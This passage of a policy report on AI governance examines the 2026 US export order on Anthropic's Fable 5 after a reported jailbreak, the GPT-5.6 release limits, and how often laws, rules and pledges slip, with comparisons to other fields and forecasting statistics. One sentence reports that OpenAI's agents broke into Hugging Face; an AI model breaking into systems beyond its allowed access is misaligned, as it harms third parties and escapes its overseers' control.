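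Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes how serious the flaw is and argues that applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost all new frontier models. The company supported letting the government block unsafe releases, but only under a law with a fair and transparent process. It later tested the Amazon findings on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model tested could write the same demonstration.

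Those tests weaken the case that this jailbreak gave attackers something new, but they do not show that Fable was safe in general, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result. The wider difficulty was that governments had no common standard for when to act on a jailbreak, as Anthropic acknowledges. It is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft criteria are how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

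Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he let approved organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Fable returned to the public the next day. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, lists three terms:

- Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them
- it would work with the government on protocols for these and future models
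- it would report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these terms or circumstances changed. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, along with computing power to test them.

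Nobody had promised the order, so it does not count as a kept commitment. It was also in tension with Trump's order of 2 June, which ruled out using the new review process to create mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the government used a different law to require a licence anyway. Planners who assumed that American control over model releases would stay voluntary were wrong, as were those who trusted the EU's original dates for the high-risk duties.

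### The softer limits on GPT-5.6

The government also slowed a launch by OpenAI, but without a legal order. Two White House offices asked the company to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied on 26 June by offering the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said such a process should not become the long-term default.

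CAISI ran more tests, and on 7 July OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July, after a 13-day limited preview. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government had given a "green light", but a White House official denied that any permission was "required or granted". Formally, the official was right, but OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models offline, so its choice was not entirely free.

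### What fast and slow measures have in common

The speed of the June actions is easier to explain alongside measures that went differently.

| Measure | Power | Targets | What prompted it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 order | Existing, used in a new way | One company | A reported jailbreak | In force 3 days after release; lifted after 18 days |
| GPT-5.6 limits | None, only a request | One company | Forecast harm | In place at launch; 13 days |
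| US review framework | Executive order | A few companies, voluntary | Forecast harm | On time |
| California's SB 53 | New law | A few companies | Forecast harm | On time |
| EU ban on AI sexual images | New law | Many companies and users | Visible victims | On time |
| EU high-risk duties | New law | Many companies and users | Gradual harm | Postponed by 12 to 16 months |
| Colorado's 2024 act | New law | Many companies | Gradual harm | Repealed before it applied |
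| UK AI bill | New law | A few companies | Forecast harm | Not introduced |

Officials moved fastest when they needed no new law and were dealing with only one company. A single company can also settle quickly. Fortune (2026) observed that Anthropic had good reasons to avoid a long fight, since it relied on federal contracts and was preparing to go public. According to Rozenshtein, the government also wanted a quick end because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry.

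Having the legal power to act does not guarantee that an agency will act quickly. In October 2025, four House committee chairmen asked BIS to use other powers it already had to address risks in areas such as undersea cables and chipmaking equipment. At the July hearing, a Republican member complained that the bureau had still not acted. BIS had also added no one to its export blacklist since October, the longest gap since 2008. The agency was therefore very fast in one case and slow in others, which suggests that political attention mattered as much as legal authority.

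Attention may have depended on the target. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic, celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on models with comparable abilities. Officials did slow another company two weeks later with the GPT-5.6 request, but that was a request rather than an order. A planner should not assume that the government would act as forcefully against a company it favours.

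A visible incident helps a measure start on time, but SB 53 did so without one. Among the new laws, a better predictor is whether companies could comply on the first day without waiting for anyone else. SB 53 mainly required documents that most of the companies it covers already published, and the EU's ban on sexual images did not depend on a technical standard. The EU's high-risk duties slipped while the standards they depended on were unfinished, and Colorado's 2024 act slipped while the rules it depended on were unwritten. The UK bill slipped because ministers became reluctant to introduce it, even though the institute that would have run the tests already existed.

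Eight hand-picked cases cannot show how much each trait contributes, especially since the fastest case had several of them. But they are evidence against a simple rule that governments act only after a disaster.

### Did speed cost durability or quality?

A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June to have the Fable order struck down (The Next Web, 2026), but Lutnick withdrew the order a week later. It is unclear whether a court has ruled on the claims. The order's most lasting effects may be Anthropic's promises of access and other companies' knowledge that the government could do the same to them.

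The measure also went beyond its aim of keeping two models from foreign users. It cut off everyone, including Americans who used Mythos to defend critical systems. R Street argues that export controls work only where there are physical goods to track. With more time, officials might have learned before the shutdown that Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality.

Quick decisions can also leave courts with little to examine, which is a legal risk, though it doesn't always defeat the measure. Earlier in 2026, the administration had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record for those actions as "slim". The court found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation, but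 an appeals court upheld a parallel designation in September, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The voluntary review framework met its deadline of 1 August, a White House official told Semafor. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House showed it only to selected companies, did not let them photograph it and had not published it by 10 September. The framework excludes open models. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it also has no process for publicly reporting incidents, a gap that became obvious after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The framework was a success if judged only by its date, but companies that had not been shown it could not tell what following it would involve.

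These weaknesses come largely from acting through letters and unpublished documents. The EU's ban on AI-generated sexual images applied within five months of signature and is just as hard to repeal as the rest of the AI Act. The ban was narrow, its wording was public, and two legislative bodies had agreed on it.

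## How often do rules and pledges slip in other fields?

AI rules and pledges are few, and many are too recent to have a final outcome. Other fields have much larger samples, including thousands of deadlines for US agencies, thousands of election promises and more than a thousand company climate targets. Studies of these commitments define success differently, so their rates are not directly comparable.

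### Deadlines that US laws set for agencies

When Congress passes a law, it often tells an agency to write the detailed rules by a certain date. *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (Atherley, 2015), a study for the R Street Institute, collected such deadlines for 1995 to 2014 from the agencies' published agendas. Agencies met 47.4% of the 2,684 deadlines with usable data. The rate was 46.0% for direct orders to carry out a new law.

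Atherley counted a deadline as met if the agency completed the required step, usually a proposed or final rule, by the due date. This standard was generous because temporary rules counted as final ones. More than 1,600 other deadlines lacked usable data, and the study measured whether agencies were late but not by how long.

The share of deadlines met varied widely from year to year. Agencies met more than 70% in 2000 but less than 35% in 2011. The number of deadlines was similar in both years (188 and 180), so the work was probably harder in 2011. Many of that year's deadlines came from two complicated new laws, one on health insurance and one on finance.

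Agencies did much better when a court set the date, meeting nearly 80% of just under 600 such deadlines. In 1993, a union and a campaign group asked the US workplace safety agency to limit exposure to hexavalent chromium, a toxic metal compound. Nine years later, the agency had not produced a rule. A court then ordered it to proceed, the parties agreed on a timetable, and the agency met both deadlines, finishing the rule in 2006.

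The threat of a court's displeasure may explain much of why agencies met court deadlines more often than statutory ones, but a negotiated timetable is also more realistic than one chosen by legislators. Court deadlines were concentrated in two agencies, but differences between agencies do not fully explain the gap. One of the two, the Environmental Protection Agency, met 64.5% of its statutory deadlines and nearly 90% of its court deadlines.

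Getting a court to set a date is difficult. Sylvester (2024) explains that some judges automatically order a late agency to act, while others treat the missed deadline as one factor to weigh.

Agencies never issue some of the rules that laws allow or require. *From Legislation to Regulation* (Yackee and Yackee, 2016) examined 390 laws from 1947 to 1987 that gave the US Interior Department power to make rules. Only 41% had led to a final rule by 1990. Many of these laws merely allowed the department to act, but even among the 72 that required a rule, the rate was 63%. Counting only laws passed by 1980, which had at least ten years to produce a rule, raises that 63% only to 67%.

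A published draft was a much better sign that a final rule would follow, as about 80% of the department's proposed rules became final. Among laws that led to a proposed rule, the median wait for the first proposal was 19 months.

Colorado's AI rules and the European Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems are the same kind of delegated work. Most of the American agencies had decades of experience and established staff, but many AI regulators are new, which would tend to delay AI rules more.

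### The Dodd-Frank financial rules

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in July 2010 after the financial crisis, required regulators to write almost 400 rules. The law firm Davis Polk tracked their progress in reports including *Dodd-Frank Two-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2012), *Dodd-Frank Three-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2013), *Dodd-Frank Four-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2014) and the six-year *Dodd-Frank Progress Report* (2016).

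| July of | Deadlines passed | Of those, rule final | Share | Share of all required rules final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 221 | 85 | 38.5% | 30.9% |
| 2013 | 279 | 107 | 38.4% | 39.7% |
| 2014 | 280 | 153 | 54.6% | 52.3% |
| 2016 | 271 | 210 | 77.5% | 70.3% |

The 77.5% of deadlines counted as met in the last row can include rules that regulators finished late. InvestmentNews' *Missed Dodd-Frank deadlines pile up on eve of anniversary* (2011) quotes Davis Polk's definition of a missed deadline as one whose rule was due but not final when the firm made its count. A rule finished three years late therefore moved from "missed" to "met".

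The table allows a rough correction. By July 2013, regulators had finished 107 of the rules whose deadlines had passed. Hardly any new deadlines passed after that, so almost all of the 103 rules they finished over the next three years must have been late. At most about 40% of the rules were on time, and the true figure is lower because some of the first 107 were late too.

Six years after the law passed, 61 of the 271 rules with expired deadlines (22.5%) were still not final, and most of these were at least three years late. Regulators had not yet proposed 32 of the 61.

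Completion rates also varied between regulators working under the same law. After four years, the agency that oversees futures and swaps had finished 50 of its 60 rules (83%), according to Fortune's *Four years on, Dodd-Frank is still unfinished* (2014). Bank regulators had finished 70 of 135 (52%), and the Securities and Exchange Commission 42 of 95 (44%). A planner who needed a particular rule would have learned more from the record of the agency writing it than from the overall average.

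Dodd-Frank resembles the EU AI Act in that legislators wrote one large law on a technical subject and left much of the detail to others. Finance and AI also both include a few very large companies that can afford to contest every draft. But financial regulators already had inspectors, data and legal powers when Dodd-Frank passed, so they had a head start over the bodies now implementing AI laws.

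### EU directives in national law

An EU directive usually binds companies only after a member state writes it into national law, a step known as transposition. Each state must do this by a deadline. The European Commission's *Enforcement tools*, part of its single-market scoreboard, reports that the average member state was overdue on 1.1% of single-market directives in 2025. The overdue directives were 9.7 months late on average, down from 11.9 months a year earlier.

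States can have 99% of directives transposed and still miss many deadlines, because the total includes old directives that they transposed years ago. Suppose 1,000 directives are in force and 30 more fall due each year. If a country transposes half of those 30 nine months late, it will have about 11 overdue directives at any moment (15 × 9/12), or 1.1% of the total, even though it misses 50% of its deadlines.

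More than half of EU member states sometimes miss the same deadline. The European Commission's *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives* lists 17 that missed the May 2026 deadline for a directive on work and residence permits. An earlier notice in the same series lists 15 that missed a September 2025 deadline on biofuels. The Commission sends these notices only when states are late, so the examples are not a random sample. Still, compared with them, the estimate that at least 12 of the 27 states were late in appointing AI authorities looks fairly ordinary.

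On average, states had transposed another 1.1% of directives incorrectly. The Commission can take a state to court, but its single-market cases last 44.5 months on average, and states that lose take an average of 64 months to comply with the ruling.

The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies without member states first having to write it into national law. That removes one source of delay for companies' duties, but not for the tasks it gives governments, such as appointing authorities and opening regulatory sandboxes.

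### EU laws postponed after adoption

The AI Act is one of several recent EU laws whose dates legislators moved after adopting them. The table shows the main changes to four others.

| Law and duty | First date | Current date | Months moved | Change in substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices: general start | 26 May 2020 | 26 May 2021 | 12 | None |
| Medical devices: end of approvals under the old rules | 26 May 2024 | End of 2027 or 2028 | 43 or 55 | Conditions for using the extra time |
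| Deforestation: large and medium companies | 30 Dec 2024 | 30 Dec 2026 | 24 | Lighter checks |
| Sustainability reports: second group of companies | 2026 | 2028 | 24 | Far fewer companies covered |
| Supply-chain checks: national laws | 26 Jul 2026 | 26 Jul 2028 | 24 | Far fewer companies covered |

The medical devices law is the closest match to the AI Act's rules for products, because both can require an outside body to assess a product before sale. Legislators first postponed the law's general start date by a year, according to DLA Piper's *Extended transition period gives medical device industry extra time to comply*. In 2023 they let many older devices stay on sale longer, but gave the riskiest ones a shorter extension, according to the Dutch health inspectorate's *Transitional periods for the MDR and IVDR*.

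In Compliance Magazine reports that the assessment bodies could not process the applications in time. Keeping the deadline could have forced useful medical devices off the market. In a Q&A republished by EUbusiness, the Commission warned of harm to patients and stressed that the law itself remained in force. The risk to patients was a stronger reason for delay than most AI companies could offer. Few people would be hurt, for example, if an employer had to stop using a CV-screening tool.

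The EU deforestation law restricts goods such as palm oil if they come from recently cleared forest. Legislators postponed it by a year in 2024 and again in 2025, according to WiseTech Academy's *The EU extends the application of the EUDR Regulation until December 2026*. CMS's *EU resets the countdown on the EUDR* (2025) calls the second round of changes far-reaching, while the European Commission's *Delay until December 2026 and other developments in the implementation* says they cut burdens on small operators but kept the law's environmental goals. At the end of October 2026, Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026) reported that the law was still expected to start, so the outcome is not yet known.

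Legislators first delayed the two sustainability laws, then cut them back. A "stop-the-clock" directive in April 2025 delayed company reporting by two years and the first supply-chain checks by one (White & Case, *Simplified, not abandoned*). The second group of companies will now first report in 2028 (Arthur Cox, *Omnibus I Directive published*).

The following February, a further directive limited reporting to companies with both more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover (Linklaters, *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU*, 2026). It also delayed the supply-chain law by another year and raised its threshold to 5,000 employees (Eubelius, *Omnibus I package*). A company with 2,000 employees that started preparing for the supply-chain law in 2024 therefore learned in 2026 that it would not have to comply.

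This section includes these four laws only because the EU postponed them, so they cannot show how often it postpones its laws. The EU's general data protection law, for example, applied on schedule in May 2018. The four cases are more useful for judging what may follow a first postponement. Legislators moved dates a second time in three of the four laws, and they narrowed or lightened three of the four. Companies that have seen one deadline move have a reason to prepare less and ask for more time.

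The changes to the sustainability laws and the AI Act both came from the Commission's drive to simplify EU law, which it began in 2025. Counting them as separate evidence would give too much weight to one political moment. The medical devices delays are older, so they are better evidence that assessment bottlenecks cause postponements under different political conditions.

### Election pledges

Governing parties keep most of their election pledges at least in part. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2016) compared 18,743 pledges from 54 campaigns in 12 countries. Parties that entered government at least partly fulfilled 5,044 of their 8,547 pledges (59%). A later version of the study, with more than 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns, also challenges the common view that parties break their promises.

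The researchers counted only pledges specific enough to test, which excluded statements such as "We support fair treatment for all." A party that promised to halve a tax but cut it by only a quarter could count as having partly kept its pledge. The study did not measure lateness, so a pledge carried out in a government's last year could score as well as one carried out in its first.

Some of the pledges were also easy to keep. In 755 of them, parties promised to leave something unchanged, and they fulfilled 89% of those. Without those pledges, the overall fulfillment rate falls to 56%.

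A high fulfilment rate does not show that pledges cause action, because many of the promised actions would probably have happened anyway. In Germany, 45% of opposition parties' pledges were at least partly fulfilled, sometimes because a governing party had promised the same thing and sometimes because nobody objected to the idea.

British governing parties did especially well, at least partly fulfilling 86% of their pledges. All five British governments in the study had a single-party majority in Parliament, as did the Labour government elected in 2024. Based on that record, the AI bill Labour promised would have looked very likely to pass. The bill's delay does not contradict the study, because Labour could still pass it before the next election, and even a narrow bill could count as partial fulfilment. But the 86% figure would have badly misled a planner who needed the bill by 2025.

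Election pledges are the natural comparison for promised AI bills, and parties risk losing votes if they break either. But most pledges in the study did not concern a fast-moving technology made largely by foreign companies. The British government became reluctant to legislate on AI partly because it wanted American investment, a concern that would not arise with a promise about school meals.

### Why summit pledges score so well

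Leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, publish lists of commitments at their yearly summits. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives scores for 20 of the 148 commitments from the 2025 summit. The average compliance score after a year was 80%, compared with 92% for the 2024 summit and 96% for the 2023 summit.

The G20, a larger and more varied group, scores lower. *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*, by the G20 Research Group, gives average compliance of 70% for 13 commitments. The G20 Research Group puts the long-run average at 71%.

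Each member scores 100% on a commitment for full compliance, 50% for partial compliance or work in progress, and 0% for failure, so an overall score of 80% does not mean that members kept 80% of their promises. The 2025 summit has 160 scores, one for each of the eight members (seven countries and the EU) on each of the 20 commitments.

| Result | Number out of 160 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 106 | 66% |
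| Partial, or in progress | 45 | 28% |
| Failure | 9 | 6% |

The wording of a commitment matters even more than the scale. Members scored 100% on promoting investment in quantum technology, which almost any research grant would satisfy, and 81% on a pledge that only repeated their commitment to peace and stability in the Middle East. They scored lowest, 31%, on a promise to write a roadmap for the trade in critical minerals, with minimum standards. No member fully complied, so the 31% is all credit for partial work.

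On scales like the G7's, a government can score higher by promising less. Suppose one government promises to "promote safe AI" and holds a conference, while another promises an inspectorate with 100 staff by January but has hired only 60 by then. On the G7 scale, the first would probably score 100% and the second 50%, although the second has done more to make AI safer.

The G7 Research Group reports that G7 members' average compliance is 92% on the AI commitments it has assessed since 2018, compared with 78% on all subjects since the summits began. But one of the 2025 commitments was to "sustain investments" in helping small companies adopt AI, which meant continuing something governments already wanted to do. The 92% is therefore weak evidence about whether governments will restrict what AI companies build. The promise at Seoul to agree on risk thresholds was more like the minerals roadmap,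 and governments missed both.

### Companies' climate targets

Voluntary climate targets are a good comparison for AI companies' safety policies because in both cases a company chooses its own goal, reports on its own progress and faces no legal penalty for changing its mind. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) traced 1,041 companies with targets for cutting emissions by 2020 and found that 88 missed their targets and another 320 (31%) stopped reporting on them.

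The failure rate depends on how one counts the 320 companies that didn't report whether they met their targets. Leaving them out gives 88 failures among 721 companies, or 12%. Counting them as slippage gives 408 out of 1,041, or 39%. The higher figure is more useful to anyone who relied on the targets, although some of the 320 may have cut their emissions as promised without reporting it. The pandemic may also have lowered the failure rate, since it reduced many companies' emissions by reducing their business.

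When 2020 came, the financial statements of Finnair, Finland's national airline, did not mention its target for that year, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Finnair had set new targets for 2025 and 2045 instead. A count based only on current targets would have missed the old one.

The media covered the failures of only three of the 88 companies. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, a summary of the study, reports that failing had no significant effect on share prices, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals. Newspapers seem to under-report the broken promises of ordinary companies, although they may over-report those of politicians.

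The leading AI companies attract much more attention. Watchdogs can follow some 20 signatories of the Seoul pledge far more easily than 1,041 companies, so AI companies may find it harder to drop a promise quietly. But the danger of an AI model, unlike emissions, has no agreed unit of measurement, so even a closely watched AI company can argue that it has done enough.

### Which of these fields is most like AI?

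No other field matches AI in every respect. The table gives rough judgements on three differences that could affect how often commitments slip.

| Field | How fast the subject changes | Who has to deliver | Cost of slipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agency rules | Slowly in most areas | Established agencies | Small unless a court steps in |
| EU directives | Slowly in most areas | 27 governments | Court cases that take years |
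| Medical devices | Moderately | Many companies and a few assessment bodies | Loss of the right to sell |
| Election pledges | Varies | One government | Lost votes |
| Summit pledges | Varies | 8 to 21 members | Mild embarrassment |
| Climate targets | Slowly | Over 1,000 companies | Almost none |
| Frontier AI | Very fast | New regulators and a few companies | From nothing to large fines |

Even if AI changes too quickly for these records to be a precise guide, its speed is a better reason to expect more slippage than less, because drafters have to revise their work as the technology changes. Each month of delay also matters more. A regulator might finish a rule on bank capital three years late and find the banks much as they were, but AI companies release new models every few months. A delay of 9.7 months, the average for overdue EU directives, could cover several generations of AI models.

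Having only a few leading AI companies could make commitments slip more or less often. California could write SB 53 for a handful of developers, most of which already published the required documents. But a few companies can also speak directly to a president or prime minister, as happened before Trump postponed his order in May 2026. The AI Act's high-risk duties, however, cover employers, banks, schools and manufacturers, so the medical devices law is a better guide to them than any record of dealings with a few AI companies.

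Penalties matter most when they fall on whoever has to do the delayed work. Companies face heavy fines under the AI Act, but those fines could not make a standards committee finish sooner. The committee is in much the same position as an American agency that has a deadline from Congress but no court order. Company safety policies have been more like climate targets, though California can now penalise a large developer for not following its published framework.

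The best comparison therefore depends on what planners are waiting for. Agency deadlines work best for rules that officials still have to write, medical devices for duties that need outside assessment, election pledges for bills that ministers have promised but not introduced, and climate targets for voluntary policies that a company can rewrite. Summit scores are the least useful of these records for AI safety, because so many of the pledges are easy for governments to keep.

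## What rates of slippage should a planner assume for AI?

Planners can take a starting rate of slippage from other fields, then use the AI record to decide whether to raise or lower it. This works only if the AI cases come from complete lists, such as every duty with a deadline in a law or every company that signed a pledge.

### What belongs in the count

Some complete lists are too long for measuring slippage because they include tasks with no deadline. In a post republished by the Future of Life Institute, Kai Zenner, a policy adviser in the European Parliament, lists 130 tasks that the EU AI Act and a related decision give the European Commission. Many have no deadline, including all 34 he took from the Act for setting up its governance system. The Commission cannot be late with those, so counting them as kept would make its record look better than it is.

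The standard of proof can affect the success rate as much as the list of commitments does. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set 21 deadlines for its first 90 days, and the White House reported that agencies had met them all. *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), looked for public evidence other than the White House's fact sheet. It confirmed 11 tasks as complete, found eight more in progress and found no conclusive evidence for the other two. The success rate is therefore 52% if one counts only confirmed results, 90% if one adds work in progress and 100% if one accepts the White House's report.

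Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* could confirm that 49 of 69 tasks (71%) were complete at 180 days. The true figure was probably higher, because agencies had good reasons not to disclose some work, such as assessments of the risks to critical infrastructure. All 13 tasks in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the federal audit mentioned earlier, were complete.

A full list makes President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws look worse than its best-known task did. The Justice Department set up its task force a day early. But Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that three tasks due on 11 March were still missing:

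- the Commerce Department's list of burdensome state laws
- its rules linking broadband funding to those laws
- a Federal Trade Commission statement on how consumer law applies to AI models.

Agencies had met one of four fixed deadlines and were at least 44 days late on the other three. The missing list also delayed a fifth task, because the Federal Communications Commission's 90-day deadline would start running only once Commerce had identified the laws.

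Promises without dates can be measured by how many are completed, but not by how late they are. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked all 103 recommendations in Trump's July 2025 plan. By late August 2026 the administration had completed seven, partly carried out 54 and begun work on nine. Progress on the other 33 could not be verified publicly. So 7% were complete and 68%, including those, showed visible progress. Agencies did best where publishing a document was enough, and worse where they needed money from Congress, construction or agreement from companies.

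### The AI record by kind of commitment

The table uses complete lists wherever they exist, except in the row on promised bills, which covers the six countries examined earlier. "On time" includes results up to about a week late, or up to a month late for the Seoul pledge. The median delay covers only late cases.

| Kind of commitment | Cases | On time | Median delay | Diluted | Lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
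| Passed law: AI Act duties on companies | 6 | 67% | 10 months | 33% | 0% |
| Delegated work: AI Act tasks for officials and standards bodies | 9 | 0% to 33% | At least 12 months | 11% | 0% |
| Executive order: Biden's, first 180 days | 69 | 71% to 100% | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Executive order: Trump's, December 2025 | 4 | 25% | Over 6 weeks | Unclear | None by April 2026 |
| Promised bills: general AI laws in six countries | 6 | 33% | About 29 months so far | 17% | 17% |
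| Company pledge: Seoul safety frameworks | 20 | 60% | Unclear | 15% to 30% | Up to 40% |
| Company goals: Anthropic's roadmap | 8 | 75% | 4.5 months | 13% | 0% |
| Company promises to pause | 6 | No dates | No dates | 50% | 17% |

The first row covers duties originally due by early December 2026. The second covers nine tasks due by then, such as appointing national authorities and writing standards. Six were late or postponed, and the outcome of the other three is unclear, so the second row gives a range. One of the six is the guidance on which systems count as high-risk. The European Commission was still consulting on drafts of it until 23 July 2026, more than five months after the deadline.

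The Seoul row counts the eight signatories without a proper framework as only possibly lapsed, since none had formally withdrawn. The range for dilution covers published frameworks that lack thresholds or conditions for halting work. The Future of Life Institute judged in July 2026 that even the updated frameworks had "weak teeth", with too few numerical thresholds and independent audits. The last row covers the six companies whose frameworks had conditions for halting both development and deployment. Four of the six had since weakened or dropped those conditions.

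The dated rows add up to 122 cases, of which at least 61% were on time. That combined rate isn't useful for planning because 57% of the cases come from Biden's order, which mostly called for documents. It wouldn't help a planner estimate when a British AI bill will arrive, for example.

The AI Act's 67% can be compared with five well-known laws elsewhere. Three of the five (60%) started on time: California's SB 53 and the South Korean and Japanese laws. Colorado's 2024 act and New York's RAISE Act did not. These are the laws that attracted attention, so they are weaker evidence than a full list would be.

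### How much can 20 companies show?

METR found that 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories had published a safety framework. This 60% rate is exact for those companies at that date, but as a forecast for the next similar pledge it is an estimate from a small sample. A confidence interval shows how far chance alone could have moved that estimate.

The Wilson interval suits small samples. If *p* is the observed share, *n* the number of cases and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, then:

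- centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)
- margin = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 20, the centre is (0.6 + 0.096) / 1.192 = 0.584. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.012 + 0.0024) / 1.192 = 0.197, so the interval runs from about 39% to 78%. Across many samples, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

Wilson's formula also gives sensible intervals for extreme results. None of the six AI Act tasks with known outcomes was on time. Wilson's formula gives an interval of 0% to 39% for the on-time rate. A simpler textbook formula would give 0% to 0%, even though six cases can't prove that officials are always late.

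Neither formula accounts for an outdated count or a different set of signatories next time. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024) names 16 companies. Ten of them (63%) published a framework, as did two of the four that joined later. The share that follow through would probably be higher for a pledge signed only by the largest American developers, and might be lower for one that many smaller companies signed.

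### Why several delays can count as one

Four of the AI Act's six company duties (67%) started on time. A single amendment, the European Union's Regulation 2026/1744, delayed the other two. If it had entered into force a week later, all six would have started on time. The six duties are therefore not independent tests of whether EU law keeps its dates.

Statisticians correct for such links by dividing the number of cases, *n*, by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ, where ρ (rho) measures how closely the outcomes move together. It is 0 if the cases are independent and 1 if they always have the same outcome.

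| ρ | Six duties are worth | 95% interval around 67% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 cases | 30% to 90% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 cases | 14% to 96% |
| 1 | 1 case | 9% to 97% |

ρ is clearly above zero, but six duties from one law are too few to estimate it, so the middle row is an illustration. Even the narrowest of these intervals is wide, so the AI Act alone can rule out very little about how often future EU duties will slip.

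Company scores have the same problem. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* reports 30 scores for each of 16 companies, or 480 in total. A company that publishes little will score badly on many indicators at once. Even a modest ρ of 0.1 within each company would make the 480 scores equivalent to about 123 independent ones.

The promises to pause are also linked, because several companies can relax their protections if a competitor does less. These promises therefore count as fewer than six independent cases.

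### How to include unfinished cases

Many AI commitments are overdue but may still arrive. Leaving them out makes delays look shorter than they are, because the slowest cases are the most likely to be missing. A survival curve avoids this by including each case for as long as it has been observed. Medical researchers use these curves to study how long patients live, but here "survival" means that a document has still not appeared.

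Take eight guidance documents, each with its own due date. Officials delivered two on time and three others 3, 6 and 12 months late. The remaining three were due 4, 8 and 15 months ago and are still missing.

| Months after due date | Documents still in the count | Delivered then | Share still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 6/8 = 75% |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 75% × 5/6 = 63% |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 63% × 3/4 = 47% |
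| 12 | 2 | 1 | 47% × 1/2 = 23% |

Each delivery multiplies the previous share by the fraction of documents still missing. The document that is four months overdue counts only in the first two rows, because nobody knows yet whether it will still be missing at six months.

The estimated median delay is six months, because that is when the share of documents still missing falls below half. The five delivered documents alone have a median delay of three months, so a planner who ignored the missing ones would underestimate the typical delay by half.

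This method assumes that the open cases will turn out like the others did, which is doubtful if the hardest documents are the newest. Lapses also need care, since a repealed rule will never arrive and should not be counted as late.

The curve of commitments met over time can be more informative than the median delay. For the Seoul frameworks it was flat, as METR listed the same 12 publishers in March and December 2025. But the EU's standards have begun to arrive, so the rest are more likely to be long delayed than to never appear.

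### From the wider record to an AI estimate

Reference-class forecasting helps planners avoid putting too much faith in their own plans. Railway and bridge planners use it because projects so often overrun. The forecaster starts with what happened in a large group of similar cases and only then looks at the details of the case at hand, because someone who starts with the details will usually find a good reason to think this project is different.

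For AI there is a step in between, because the wider samples are large but only roughly similar, while the AI samples are similar but small. A weighted average can combine them:

estimated slip rate = (*w* × *r* + *s*) / (*w* + *n*)

Here *r* is the slip rate in the wider sample, *n* is the number of AI cases and *s* is the number of those that slipped. The weight *w* is a judgement about how many AI cases the wider sample should count as.

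For delegated work, the natural wider sample is US agencies, which missed 54% of their deadlines for carrying out new laws. All six of the AI Act tasks with known outcomes slipped. If the US record counts as much as ten AI cases, the estimate is (10 × 0.54 + 6) / (10 + 6) = 71%. Counting the six tasks as only three, because they share causes, lowers it to 65%. Keeping all six but tripling the weight of the US record lowers it to 62%. These choices are arbitrary, but the estimate is not very sensitive to them.

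Legislators have already moved the date for the AI Act's duties on listed high-risk uses once, to December 2027. Of the four other EU laws examined earlier whose dates they had already moved once, three had a date moved again. That is 75%, but the Wilson interval runs from 30% to 95%, and two of the four laws belong to the same political campaign for simpler rules.

A reasonable estimate is a 60% chance that at least some of the duties for high-risk systems will be postponed again. Most of the standards for these systems were still unfinished in October 2026, which makes another delay more likely. It is less likely because one standard is already usable and legislators rejected a flexible start in favour of a fixed date. A planner should lower the estimate if several more standards appear by mid-2027, and raise it as soon as the Commission proposes a new date.

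### Recommended rates

The rates below are this report's own estimates. For dated commitments, they give the chance of missing the original date by more than a week. For promises to hold back a model, they give the chance that the company weakens or drops the promise within about three years. The low and high columns give values the record could still support, not formal 95% intervals. The last column gives a central estimate of the chance that the measure ends up much weaker or disappears, whether or not it is late.

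| Kind of commitment | Low | Central | High | Delay if late | Weakened or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty in a passed law that companies can meet unaided | 10% | 20% | 35% | 4 to 9 months | 15% |
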